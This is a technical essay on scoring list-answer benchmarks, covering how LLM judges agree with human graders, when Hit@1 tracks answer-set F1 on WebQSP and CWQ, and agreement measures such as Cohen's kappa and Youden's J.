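The 0.965 correlation with human scores is for whole lists. On single elements, the judge agreed with a person 92.8% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.793. Because the human graders followed the same criteria as the judge prompt, the test shows that the judge applies those criteria much as people do, but not whether the criteria are sensible. For example, it can't show whether the judge is right to give no partial credit for the Chase Center.

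For the three models in the test, the judge's average scores were 0.014 to 0.028 lower than people's. The gap varied more by topic. It was 0.053 for places of interest, while for lifestyle questions the judge's scores were slightly higher than people's. Comparisons between topics are therefore somewhat less reliable than comparisons between models.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also scored the same pairs without a judge, counting a pair as correct if its word overlap reached 0.5. This method agreed with people on 89.3% of elements, with a kappa of 0.735. Using the judge instead removes about a third of these disagreements, perhaps a smaller improvement than the World Series example would suggest.

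A word-overlap threshold is a decent, cheap substitute for the judge on lists of names but not on lists of records, a difference that isn't visible in the average. On questions that ask only for names, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 43.0% with the judge and 41.5% with the threshold. On questions with several attributes, it scores 22.4% with the judge and 39.0% with the threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the same pattern, with a gap of about one point on simple questions and 18 points on complex ones. The reason is probably the same as with "1990 World Series", since an element with one wrong attribute out of five still shares most of its words with the reference.

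Another way to save calls is to show the judge the whole list and ask for one verdict. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran say that this "correlates poorly with human evaluation", because a judge tends to accept the whole list when most of its elements look plausible. This is believable, but they give no figures, so it is unclear how much accuracy judging each element separately adds.

Smaller judges gave similar scores to the default judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters. Three Qwen 3.5 models, with 27, 9 and 4 billion parameters, regraded all 9,045 answers from Claude Opus 4.6. Their scores for individual questions differed from the default judge's by 0.022 to 0.024 on average, with rank correlations of at least 0.966.

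This is encouraging for anyone on a small budget, but the comparison is with another judge rather than with people, so it would miss errors that all the judges share. It also covers only one model's outputs. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that small judges produce nearly identical rankings of models, but they measured a ranking of questions. The 27-billion-parameter judge gave Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 0.362, compared with 0.346 from the default judge. That difference is about as large as the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the best model in the main results table, so scores from different judges shouldn't appear in the same ranking. Rerunning the default judge five times moved any model's average by at most 0.0017.

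### How other benchmarks score sets

Benchmarks that use answer-set F1 differ in what else they report. *QAMPARI* adds the share of questions with an F1 of at least 0.5 and the share with a recall of at least 0.8. These measures can show differences between systems that average F1 does not. Two versions of one system, which differ in how they search for passages, have F1 scores of 30.5% and 32.4%. The version with the lower F1 finds at least 80% of the answers for 31.2% of questions, compared with 15% for the other, so it is the better choice for someone who needs nearly complete lists.

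*CaLM* (2024) scores the same dataset more leniently, counting recall as 100% once a system gives five correct answers. This avoids penalizing a model for not writing out 50 names, but it changes the task from listing every answer to listing five, so the scores are not comparable with the original ones.

Gupta and colleagues use F1 as the main score for their 900 prompts, but also sort every response into one of four categories: fully correct, fully incorrect, partially correct, and correct with extraneous answers. The best system at release, Gemini Deep Research Agent, had an F1 of 81.9% but was fully correct on only 66.1% of prompts. On another 10.3%, it gave every reference answer but also added wrong ones. The two scores can rank systems differently. GPT-5 was ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview on fully correct responses (59.4% against 56.6%, a difference within the margin of error) but behind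 on F1 (73.2% against 76.9%).

Gupta and colleagues say that F1 is the same as exact-match accuracy for prompts with one correct answer, but this holds only if the system gives one answer. In their example, a system asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra or Sydney". They classify this as a failure, but its F1 is $2 \cdot 1/(1+2) = 0.67$.

The paper's judge grades all the answers in a single call instead of grading pairs one at a time. It returns a true-or-false verdict for each reference answer and a list of any extra answers, which give $k$, $n$ and $m$. This takes fewer calls than the ListQA approach and gives more detail than one verdict on the whole list. The paper doesn't report how often the judge agrees with people.

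All of these metrics give credit for lucky guesses, because they score only the final list. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) uses a stricter version of precision and recall in its benchmark, LiveDRBench. A wrong claim scores zero, and so does a correct claim if all the subclaims that support it are wrong.

When the answer is a table, the evaluator also has to choose whether to count rows or cells. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to fill in large tables from the web, such as one with the date, tour, country, city and venue of all 533 Taylor Swift concerts over 15 years. The scorer matches rows by a key column, here the date, and checks each cell with a rule for its type or with an LLM judge. Agents built on OpenAI's o3 scored 57.3% when the scorer counted cells, 37.8% when it counted rows, and 5.1% when it required a perfect table. People working alone scored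 82.4%, 69.2% and 20% on the same measures. *A-MapReduce* (2026), which tests a newer agent system on the benchmark, also reports a column-level F1.

Scoring smaller units gives more credit to answers that are nearly right. Token F1 is the extreme case, since it gives "1990 World Series" credit for two words out of three. Counting cells is easier to defend, because a correct venue is useful even if the date beside it is wrong, whereas the reader learns nothing new from the words "World Series". The same value can correctly appear in several cells, as "Australia" does in the concert table, so Wong and colleagues count each occurrence separately.

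Their scorer agreed with people on 97.8% to 98.3% of items, depending on the judge. This is higher than for ListQA, but the two figures are not directly comparable. While building the benchmark, Wong and colleagues had both the scorer and human experts grade a response to every task, and they revised any task on which the two scores were less than 95% similar. They then measured agreement on the resulting tasks, so part of the agreement comes from these revisions.

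## When Hit@1 tracks F1 and when it does not

Many papers on knowledge graph question answering put Hit@1 in the main results table and report F1 only in an appendix or not at all. This does little harm if the two scores rise and fall together. Part of their relationship follows from their definitions, and the rest depends on the questions and the systems being compared.

### What follows from the definitions

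Answer-set F1 is $2k/(n+m)$, where $k$ is the number of matches, $m$ the number of answers the system gives and $n$ the number of reference answers. If $n = m = 1$, F1 is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and so is Hit@1 under every definition of that metric. The two metrics can differ only if the system gives several answers or the dataset lists several.

The any-answer hit is 0 exactly when $k = 0$, and so is F1, so these two metrics always agree about complete failures. If there is at least one match, the hit is 1, but F1 can be anywhere in the range

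$$\frac{2}{n+m} \;\le\; F_1 \;\le\; \frac{2\min(n,m)}{n+m}.$$

If at least one answer is correct, F1 is lowest with a single match and highest when every answer in the smaller of the two sets, predicted or correct, has a match. A system that gives five answers to the World Series question and gets at least one right scores between 0.20 and 1. A system that gives 20 answers can't score above 0.40.

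The same reasoning works for averages. Let $H$ be the share of $N$ questions with a hit, and let $\bar F_{\text{hit}}$ be the average F1 on those questions alone, or "F1 on hits" for short. The other questions add nothing to F1, so

$$\text{mean } F_1 = H \cdot \bar F_{\text{hit}}, \qquad H - \text{mean } F_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{hits}} (1 - F_1).$$

Mean F1 can therefore never exceed the mean any-answer hit. The gap between them is the sum of 1 − F1 over the questions with a hit, divided by the total number of questions. Dividing the published mean F1 by the published mean any-answer hit gives the average F1 on questions with a hit. If this average is close to 1, the two published means are close too. If it is much lower but about the same for every system, the two means are far apart but still rank the systems in the same order.

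These identities can also help find mistakes. Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, answering CWQ questions without a knowledge graph, scored 40.89% on both Hits@1 and F1. If both figures were right, the model would have given the complete set of answers and nothing else whenever it got one right. On WebQSP, its F1 on hits is 75%, so the CWQ entry is probably a copying error.

First-answer Hit@1, which Xu and colleagues use, can be lower than F1. For example, the World Series list that starts with "2020" scores 0 on first-answer Hit@1 but 0.91 on F1. Mean F1 is higher than mean first-answer Hit@1 whenever the total F1 on questions with a wrong first answer is greater than the total amount by which F1 falls short of 1 on questions with a correct first answer.

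In practice, F1 is sometimes higher than first-answer Hit@1. *Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports the any-answer hit, first-answer Hit@1 and F1 for ten systems. On CWQ, one of these systems, DoG, has an any-answer hit of 58.4%, an F1 of 47.5% and a first-answer Hit@1 of 43.0%. For another, RPO-RAG, F1 is also slightly higher than first-answer Hit@1 (61.2% against 60.3%). So if F1 is higher than Hit@1 in a results table, the Hit@1 column can't be the any-answer hit that Liu and colleagues publish under that name, unless one of the numbers is wrong.

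### A close match on WebQSP

Mavromatis and colleagues tested whether F1 follows Hit@1, which they count as a hit when any of the system's answers is correct. On their 500-question subset of WebQSP, their system had a Hit@1 of 80.2% and an F1 of 78.8%. Its F1 therefore averaged 98% on the questions where it had a hit, which means that when it found any correct answer, it usually gave almost exactly the right set.

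The paper calls the experiment preliminary, and the experiment includes only the questions for which the system's generated paths could run on the graph. The paper doesn't say how many questions that leaves. The same 80.2% also appears in another table without this restriction, which makes it harder to tell what the comparison covers.

The method also tends to keep Hit@1 and F1 close. The system follows a path of relations, such as the one from Stan Kasten to the Dodgers' championships, and returns every entity at the end of it. If the path is right, the system returns all five titles and both scores are 1, but if it is wrong, the system usually returns nothing correct and both are 0. A language model answering from memory might name only two titles, and partial lists like this make the two scores differ.

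Returning everything at the end of a path is correct only if the question asks for all of it. The question about presidents who graduated from Harvard and took office after 2000 adds two conditions, so it does not ask for everything. According to Yuan and colleagues, 71% of WebQSP test questions have no such conditions, compared with 33% of CWQ questions. A path-following system can therefore get the whole set right more easily on WebQSP.

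Other path-following systems don't show such a close match, even on WebQSP. When Yuan and colleagues made their system ignore all conditions and return everything at the end of the path, it had a Hits@1 of 89.5% and an F1 of 75.6%. That 14-point gap is ten times the one that Mavromatis and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the 500-question subset has a smaller graph, with 1.5 million facts against 16.3 million for the full dataset, so there may be fewer wrong entities at the end of each path. The close match that Mavromatis and colleagues found is good evidence for one method on one set of questions, but it is poor evidence that Hit@1 can stand in for F1 elsewhere.

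### Filters that change F1 but not Hit@1

The clearest evidence that Hit@1 and F1 can diverge comes from experiments that change only one part of a system. In Yuan and colleagues' full system, RouterKGQA, a small language model writes a path and a list of conditions, a larger one repairs paths that lead nowhere, and a program turns the result into a database query. They tested the effect of the conditions using a version without the repair step. They also tested GCR with its own language-model filter, with no filter, and with RouterKGQA's conditions in place of the filter. Hits@1 is the any-answer hit in all of these experiments.

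| System | Dataset | Hits@1 | F1 | F1 on hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterKGQA without repair | CWQ | 88.05 | 82.12 | 93.3 |
| The same, without conditions | CWQ | 88.28 | 46.60 | 52.8 |
| RouterKGQA without repair | WebQSP | 89.02 | 84.68 | 95.1 |
| The same, without conditions | WebQSP | 89.45 | 75.56 | 84.5 |
| GCR without a filter | WebQSP | 92.13 | 57.00 | 61.9 |
| GCR with its own filter | WebQSP | 91.68 | 75.27 | 82.1 |
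| GCR with RouterKGQA's filter | WebQSP | 87.13 | 83.95 | 96.4 |

On CWQ, removing the conditions adds only about eight hits among 3,531 questions but lowers F1 by 35.5 points. F1 on hits falls from 93% to 53%. If a list contains every correct answer and has an F1 of 53%, it also has nearly two wrong answers for each correct one. A user would notice that many wrong answers immediately, but Hits@1 does not measure them.

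The same change lowers F1 by only 9.1 points on WebQSP, partly because only 29% of WebQSP questions have conditions, compared with 67% of CWQ questions. But if only those questions lose F1, they lose an average of about 32 points on WebQSP and 53 on CWQ, so the conditions in CWQ questions probably also exclude more wrong answers.

Conditions that name an entity, such as "Harvard", matter most. Without them, F1 on CWQ falls to 58.3%, compared with 71.2% without numeric conditions and 80.7% without conditions on text strings. Hits@1 stays between 87.2% and 88.7% in all three cases. Although a looser query should return more answers, Hits@1 falls slightly when only the entity conditions are missing, probably because of questions with a superlative. For example, if a system looks for the oldest president who went to Harvard but drops the Harvard condition, it returns a single wrong answer, the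 oldest president overall.

The GCR results are more troubling for anyone who relies on one metric, because a change can move the two in opposite directions. Replacing GCR's filter with RouterKGQA's conditions lowers Hits@1 on WebQSP by 4.6 points and raises F1 by 8.7. A team using only one of these metrics would adopt or reject the new filter depending on which it chose. Hits@1 drops because the system now gives no correct answer to about 75 more questions. Those failures lower F1 too, but shorter lists with fewer wrong answers on other questions raise it by more.

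On CWQ, the same replacement raises Hits@1 from 74.6% to 80.5% and F1 from 62.9% to 68.1%. The unfiltered system's any-answer hit was 75.0%, and a filter that only deletes answers can't raise it. The replacement must therefore also add some correct answers, so the CWQ result doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

Picking the right answers from mostly wrong candidates is arguably the hardest part of question answering over a graph, but Gao and colleagues' retrieval measurements show that it need not raise the any-answer hit. SubgraphRAG, one of the systems they compare, first collects facts from the graph and then has GPT-4o pick the answers. On WebQSP, the entities it collects have a recall of 90.6% but a precision of only 7.2%, for an F1 of 10.3%. The any-answer hit is never lower than recall, so it must be at least 90.6% before GPT-4o picks the answers. Afterward, F1 is 76.1% and the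 any-answer hit is 89.9%.

### Rankings of systems

People often use a metric only to find out which system is better. For this purpose, Hit@1 could replace F1 even if the two averages were far apart, as long as both put the systems in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of system $i$ and there are $s$ systems without ties, then

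$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{s(s^2-1)}.$$

A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they have no overall relationship and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Yuan and colleagues report both Hit@1 and F1 for eight full systems on WebQSP. In two of these, PoG and ToG, a language model explores the knowledge graph step by step.

| System | Hits@1 (rank) | F1 (rank) | F1 on hits |
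|---|---|---|---|
| GCR | 91.68 (1) | 75.27 (4) | 82.1 |
| RouterKGQA | 91.15 (2) | 86.38 (1) | 94.8 |
| GNN-RAG | 90.73 (3) | 73.49 (5) | 81.0 |
| MemQ | 88.74 (4) | 77.90 (3) | 87.8 |
| ChatKBQA | 86.33 (5) | 82.13 (2) | 95.1 |
| RoG | 86.18 (6) | 70.24 (6) | 81.5 |
| PoG | 83.13 (7) | 61.15 (7) | 73.6 |
| ToG | 77.20 (8) | 50.04 (8) | 64.8 |

The squared differences add up to 24, so the correlation is $1 - 6 \cdot 24/(8 \cdot 63) = 0.71$. It looks fairly good only because the three weakest systems have the same ranks on both metrics. Among the other five, the correlation is $1 - 6 \cdot 24/(5 \cdot 24) = -0.20$.

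Five systems are far too few to show that the metrics are inversely related, because a random order would often give a correlation like −0.2. Looking only at the top of a table also tends to lower the correlation, because the systems there are more alike. Still, these are the systems that people choose between, and their Hits@1 order barely predicts their F1 order. GCR ranks first on Hits@1 but is 11 points behind RouterKGQA on F1.

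On CWQ, the same eight systems have a correlation of 0.98, and only MemQ and ChatKBQA swap places. The rankings agree better here than on WebQSP, even though conditions matter more on CWQ. Mean F1 is the product of $H$ and F1 on hits, so its order depends on which of the two varies more between systems. On CWQ, Hits@1 ranges from 61% to 90%, which is wide enough to determine the order of most pairs. On WebQSP, the top five systems are within 5.4 points of each other on Hits@1, while their F1 on hits ranges from 81% to 95%. ChatKBQA has about 6% fewer hits than GCR in relative terms, but its F1 on hits is 16% higher, so its mean F1 is higher.

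The ten systems in Gao and colleagues' comparison show the same difference between the datasets. The any-answer hit correlates with F1 at 0.60 on WebQSP and 0.99 on CWQ. First-answer Hit@1 correlates with F1 at 0.85 on WebQSP and 0.92 on CWQ, so neither version of Hit@1 is always the better substitute for F1.

The correlation is only 0.60 mostly because of DoG, which ranks first on the any-answer hit (91.2%) and eighth on F1 (56.1%). Without DoG, it would be 0.92. First-answer Hit@1 ranks DoG last, because its first answer is right for only 66.9% of questions. A single system that gives long or badly ordered lists can therefore determine whether a metric looks adequate, and a new system may well do the same.

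DeepSearchQA allows a similar comparison outside knowledge graphs. Gupta and colleagues report the share of fully incorrect responses, and subtracting it from 100% gives the any-answer hit. The best agent has an any-answer hit of 90.1% and an F1 of 81.9%. The ten systems rank almost identically on the two metrics, which have a correlation of 0.99. Only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview swap places, and their difference in hits is within the margin of error.

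This agreement is easy to get, because the systems' any-answer hit ranges widely, from 29% to 90%. Systems that find a correct answer more often also give better lists when they do, with F1 on hits rising from 77% for the weakest system to about 91% for the best. But systems with similar any-answer hits can still differ in F1. GPT-5 and o3 Deep Research have any-answer hits of 80.1% and 79.9%, yet GPT-5 is nearly seven points ahead on F1.

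These correlations also depend on how well each group ran the systems. GNN-RAG's any-answer hit on WebQSP is 90.7% in Yuan and colleagues' results but 81.1% in Gao and colleagues'. The lower figure would move GNN-RAG from third to seventh place in the table above. With so few systems, one change like this can shift a correlation noticeably.

### The case for Hits@1 as the main metric

In *Reasoning of Large Language Models over Knowledge Graphs with Super-Relations*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) use Hits@1 as the main metric to evaluate ReKnoS on nine datasets. ReKnoS groups related relations so that a language model can consider many paths at once. They chose Hits@1 because it follows earlier work on ToG and because some of the datasets, such as T-REx and zsRE, have only one correct answer per question. They consider F1 less meaningful for these datasets and call Hits@1 the most reliable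 metric for single-answer tasks.

Comparability with earlier work is a sensible reason to report Hits@1, although a weaker one in a field where papers calculate it differently. The argument about single answers is weak, because F1 is at least as informative as the any-answer hit on single-answer datasets. If a system gives one answer, F1 equals Hits@1. If it hedges, as with "Canberra or Sydney", F1 falls below 1 but the any-answer hit does not.

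A better argument for Hit@1 is that F1 needs a reliable way to split an output into separate answers. If a scorer splits one correct sentence into four fragments, F1 counts three wrong answers that the model never gave. A text hit avoids this problem because it only searches the output for a reference string. But this is a reason to fix the output format, and the problem doesn't arise for systems that return a list of entities from a database.

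Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that F1 is useful for questions with several answers, and they report both Hit@1 and F1 for three datasets. They compare ReKnoS with ToG and KG-Agent, which gives a language model a set of tools for exploring the graph. ReKnoS scores highest on both metrics on all three datasets, so the choice of metric doesn't affect the comparison's main claim.

On GrailQA, another dataset of questions about Freebase, the other two systems are roughly tied on Hits@1, but ToG leads on F1. KG-Agent's Hits@1 is 68.9% and ToG's is 68.7%, a difference of two questions out of the 1,000 that Wang and colleagues sampled. Over five runs, the standard deviation of Hits@1 was 2.1 points for KG-Agent and 1.5 for ToG. ToG's F1 is 66.6%, against 65.3% for KG-Agent. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that ToG can give more complete answer sets, but a higher F1 could also come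 from fewer wrong answers, and on WebQSP ToG's F1 is almost 13 points below KG-Agent's.

A second, larger reversal occurs on WebQSP, where GNN-RAG has a higher Hits@1 than ReKnoS (82.8% against 81.1%) but a much lower F1 (73.5% against 79.5%). Wang and colleagues conclude that GNN-RAG generally does better, which is true on Hits@1 but not on F1. A reader who wants complete lists with few wrong answers would prefer ReKnoS.

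This reversal is plausible, but the numbers behind it may not be comparable. For GNN-RAG, Wang and colleagues report a Hits@1 of 82.8% and Yuan and colleagues report 90.7%, although their F1 scores match to within rounding. For RoG, the two F1 scores are similar, but Wang and colleagues' Hits@1 is six points lower. Wang and colleagues' Hits@1 figures for these two systems are therefore probably first-answer scores.

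Reported F1 scores for ToG on WebQSP vary much more than its Hits@1. Wang and colleagues report a Hits@1 of 76.2% and an F1 of 64.3%, while Yuan and colleagues report 77.2% and 50.0%. Gao and colleagues report a first-answer Hit@1 of 72.1% and an F1 of 50.9%. The papers used different language models with ToG, which may have produced answer lists of different lengths, or they may have calculated F1 differently. If Wang and colleagues used a more generous calculation for the systems they ran themselves, ReKnoS's lead over GNN-RAG on F1 is smaller than it appears. The only way to be sure would be to score the saved outputs of both systems with the same code.

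### When to expect agreement

The most useful property of a dataset for predicting whether Hit@1 tracks F1 is the share of its questions that have a single reference answer. If a system also gives a single answer to such a question, a hit means an F1 of 1. The gap between the mean any-answer hit and mean F1 is therefore at most the share of questions that have a hit and more than one reference or predicted answer. If 90% of questions have one reference and the system always gives one answer, the two averages are within ten points of each other. But a system that lists five guesses for every question can have a large gap on any dataset.

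For questions with several reference answers, average Hit@1 and F1 stay close if the system tends to return either all the correct answers or none. Path-following and query-writing systems do this when the path or query expresses everything the question asks for. ChatKBQA, which writes full queries, has an F1 on hits of 95% on both WebQSP and CWQ. Systems that ignore conditions or pass on unfiltered candidates have a much lower F1 on hits. A high share of questions with conditions is therefore a good warning sign that Hit@1 and F1 may differ, but mainly for systems that handle conditions badly.

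Whether Hit@1 ranks systems in the same order as F1 depends on how much their F1 on hits differs. The rankings usually agree if some systems find correct answers far more often than others, as on CWQ. Hit@1 becomes unreliable when systems have similar hit rates but give different numbers of answers. This is often the case when a tuned system is compared with its untuned version, since their hit rates are similar by design. Hit@1 is therefore least reliable for the small improvements that many papers use it to demonstrate.

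Hit@1 and F1 may also stop correlating once developers start to optimize for Hit@1, because longer lists are an easy way to raise the any-answer hit. Gao and colleagues trained a language model to generate paths and compared several rewards. One was given for any path that reached at least one correct answer, and their own also depended on how well the path fit the question. On WebQSP, the simple reward gave a slightly higher any-answer hit (91.2% against 91.0%) and a lower F1 (80.6% against 81.9%), as expected. On CWQ, it was worse on both metrics.

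The effect was small, probably because the reward didn't apply to the step where GPT-4o chose the final answers from the entities that the paths reached. Rewarding paths for their F1 gave an F1 of 80.9% on WebQSP and 60.4% on CWQ, both lower than with the learned reward. Rewarding the final list would test more directly whether training for hits leads to padded answers.

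## How to test whether two graders agree

Mavromatis and colleagues also compared Hit@1 with an LLM judge on their two 500-question subsets. On WebQSP, Hit@1 was 86.6% and the judge's score was 86.8%. On CWQ, the two scores were 73.6% and 74.2%. The researchers take this as a sign that the metrics align, but call the evaluation preliminary. Similar totals don't show that the two graders accepted the same answers.

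### Equal totals can hide disagreements

String matching accepted 433 of the 500 WebQSP answers and the judge accepted 434, but these totals don't determine how many answers the two graders disagreed on. Let $b$ be the number of answers that only the judge accepted, and $c$ the number that only string matching accepted. The totals show that $b - c = 1$, but the number of disagreements is $b + c$. If $c$ is 0, the graders disagree on one answer. If string matching accepted all 66 answers that the judge rejected, then $c$ is 66, $b$ is 67 and the graders disagree on 133 answers.

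| | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that string matching accepted | 433 | 368 |
| Answers that the judge accepted | 434 | 371 |
| Fewest possible disagreements | 1 | 3 |
| Disagreements to expect if the verdicts are unrelated | 115 | 193 |
| Most possible disagreements | 133 | 261 |

A judge that marked 434 WebQSP answers correct at random would match the Hit@1 total as closely as the real judge did.

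The real judge surely did better than that, but dozens of disagreements could still cancel out. Hit@1 here uses exact string matching, so it rejects "1963" as an answer to the World Series question, although a judge will probably accept it. Hit@1 also gives full marks to a list with one correct title and four wrong ones, which a judge may well reject. The totals would stay close if both kinds of answer were about equally common.

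The judge's total of 434 may also be a sum of points rather than a count of correct answers. For another dataset in the same paper, the judge gave 1 point for a correct result, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. If it used the same scale here, fewer than 434 answers may have been fully correct.

Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the judge gives the same grades as string matching, including the wrong ones. Testing whether either grader is accurate requires comparing its grades with human grades, answer by answer.

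### The confusion matrix and Cohen's kappa

A confusion matrix sorts answers into four groups according to the verdicts of two graders. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, give one for a benchmark on South Korean fire-safety law. Its 876 real questions come from a government petition portal, together with the National Fire Agency's official answers. GPT-4o acted as the judge and compared each model's answer with the official one. Two of the researchers then graded a set of GPT-4o's own answers, which gave this matrix:

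| | People: correct | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Percent agreement, or item-level agreement, is the share of answers that both graders give the same verdict. Here it is 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3%.

The other two cells show that most of the judge's errors are strict. Strict errors make up 10.8% of all answers and lenient errors only 0.9%. The judge rejected 15% of correct answers (10.8/72.0) and accepted 3.2% of wrong ones (0.9/28.0). Its acceptances are much more reliable than its rejections, since people agreed with 98.6% of the acceptances but considered 28% of the rejected answers correct.

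Chae and colleagues found that strict errors were most common when the official answer was short and the model's answer gave more detail. The human graders had the relevant legal documents and could check such details, but the judge's prompt contained only the question, the official answer and the model's answer. In some of the lenient errors, the judge accepted a general answer that left out a necessary body, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

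Percent agreement has a weakness, which is that two graders who accept most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect from unrelated verdicts with the same totals, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

In the fire-safety study, the judge accepted 62.1% of answers and people accepted 72.0%. If the verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.621 × 0.720 = 44.7% of answers and both would reject 0.379 × 0.280 = 10.6%, so $p_e$ is 0.553. Kappa is then

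$$\kappa = \frac{0.883 - 0.553}{1 - 0.553} = 0.74.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for anything worse. Researchers often describe values between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial", but this is only a convention. It is more useful to compare the judge's kappa with the kappa between people. The two human graders in this study had a kappa of 0.88, so the judge agreed with people less than the two graders agreed with each other.

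The totals also limit how high kappa can be. The judge accepted 9.9 percentage points fewer answers than people did, so it disagreed with them on at least 9.9% of answers, and its kappa could not have been higher than 0.78. Almost all of the disagreement comes from the judge rejecting answers that people accepted. A consistent error in one direction is easier to fix, either with a better prompt or by correcting the total.

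### When nearly all answers are correct

Kappa depends on how many of the answers are correct, even if the judge's behavior doesn't change. Suppose that the judge always rejects 15% of correct answers and accepts 3.2% of wrong ones, as in the fire-safety study, but grades systems of different quality:

| Share of answers that are correct | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.9% | 0.82 |
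| 72% | 88.3% | 0.74 |
| 95% | 85.6% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 85.1% | 0.10 |

The judge is equally good in every row. But when 99% of answers are correct, the correct answers it rejects far outnumber the wrong answers it catches, so kappa is close to zero. A low kappa on an easy dataset therefore doesn't necessarily mean the judge is bad, and kappas from datasets of different difficulty are hard to compare.

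Percent agreement is even more misleading here. In the third row, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with people on 95% of the answers, while the judge that reads them agrees on only 85.6%. Kappa at least ranks the two judges correctly, because it is 0 for the one that accepts everything.

In the extreme case, people give every answer the same label. Observed and expected agreement are then equal, so kappa is 0 for any judge that makes at least one mistake. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe a case of this in RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is better. The standard data-loading code always puts the better response in position A, so the correct label is always "A" and every judge gets a kappa of 0. When they randomized the order, kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

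The simplest solution is to report the strict and lenient error rates separately, next to kappa. Their sum also gives a summary measure called Youden's J:

$$J = 1 - \text{strict error rate} - \text{lenient error rate}.$$

A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has a J of 0. In the table above, J is 0.82 in every row. J is still hard to estimate from little data. If 99% of answers are correct, a sample of 200 contains about two wrong ones, which is too few to estimate the lenient error rate.

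### A large study of kappa on preference tasks

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, with about 541,000 judgments in total. On MT-Bench, kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 points below raw agreement for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.51, and its raw agreement was 84.9%.

These figures come from a preference task, in which the judge decides which of two chatbot responses is better or whether they are tied. There is no reference answer, and people often disagree about which response they prefer. A judge that compares "1963" with a list of World Series titles has an easier task, so it would be a mistake to subtract 33 to 41 points from the agreement figures of question-answering studies. In the fire-safety study, the gap between raw agreement and kappa is about 14 points.

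Chance agreement also doesn't seem to explain most of the gap between the raw agreement of 84.9% and the kappa of 0.51 on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to the three roughly balanced labels, which give a chance agreement of about one third. But with that chance agreement, a raw agreement of 84.9% corresponds to a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably arises because their raw agreement excludes pairs that people labeled as ties, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, the two numbers describe different sets of items, and a judge that rarely predicts ties will score much lower on kappa.

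The gap is smaller on the other two benchmarks. It averages about 24 points on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, and about 10 points on RewardBench.

Judges rank differently on preference and correctness benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B has the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with human preferences, but ranks 20th of 21 on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. Minimax M2.7 goes from 17th to fifth. Some of this movement is noise because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench are close together, but on JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88. A good result on a preference benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognize correct answers. Norman and colleagues recommend validating judges on at least one benchmark of each kind. A few hundred human labels on the dataset being scored are more informative than either benchmark.

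### Correlation is not agreement

When graders give points instead of yes-or-no verdicts, researchers often report a correlation. Pearson's correlation coefficient $r$ measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, not whether the scores are the same. If a judge gives every answer 20 points fewer than a person does, $r$ is 1 although the two never agree. With a pass mark of 50, the judge fails every answer that the person passes with a score between 50 and 69.

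*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) reports several measures of agreement for the same data, which shows how they differ. The benchmark consists of German law problems that require long written solutions, and a judge based on GPT-5.4-mini scores each solution from 0 to 100. On 45 solutions that people also graded, the judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average human score. Kappa for the pass/fail decision was 0.60.

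The judge's average score differed from the human average by only 0.01 points because scores that were too high and too low canceled out. On a typical solution, the judge was off by 10.8 points. This is the same problem as with the WebQSP totals, except that here the individual errors are known. The judge may be good enough for comparing the averages of large groups, but it is not good enough for telling a student whether they passed.

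As with rankings of systems, a high correlation is easier to get when the answers vary widely in quality. This probably helps explain why the ListQA metric correlated strongly with people's scores on whole lists.

### Can the judge replace a human grader?

None of these numbers shows how much agreement is enough. A kappa of 0.74 may be excellent on a task where people barely agree with each other, but poor on one where they always agree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore compares the judge with the people it would replace.

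Several people first grade the same answers. The test then leaves out one person, $j$, and uses the others as the standard. For each answer, it compares how close the judge is to the other graders with how close person $j$ is to them. Let $\rho^{\text{judge}}_j$ be the share of answers on which the judge does at least as well as person $j$, and $\rho^{\text{person}}_j$ the share on which person $j$ does at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both. The judge beats person $j$ if the data show with statistical significance that

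$$\rho^{\text{judge}}_j > \rho^{\text{person}}_j - \varepsilon.$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ lets the judge be slightly worse than a person, because the judge is cheaper and faster. The allowance is higher when the people are experts, whose time costs more. The researcher repeats the comparison for every person, then calculates the winning rate $\omega$, the share of people whom the judge beats. The judge passes if $\omega$ is at least 0.5.

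Nagl and colleagues used this test with five reviewers, three of whom graded each solution without knowing who wrote it. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.15 and tested six judges. On solutions written by people, with or without AI help, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat three of the five reviewers, a winning rate of 0.60, and passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each beat two and failed, and the other two judges did worse.

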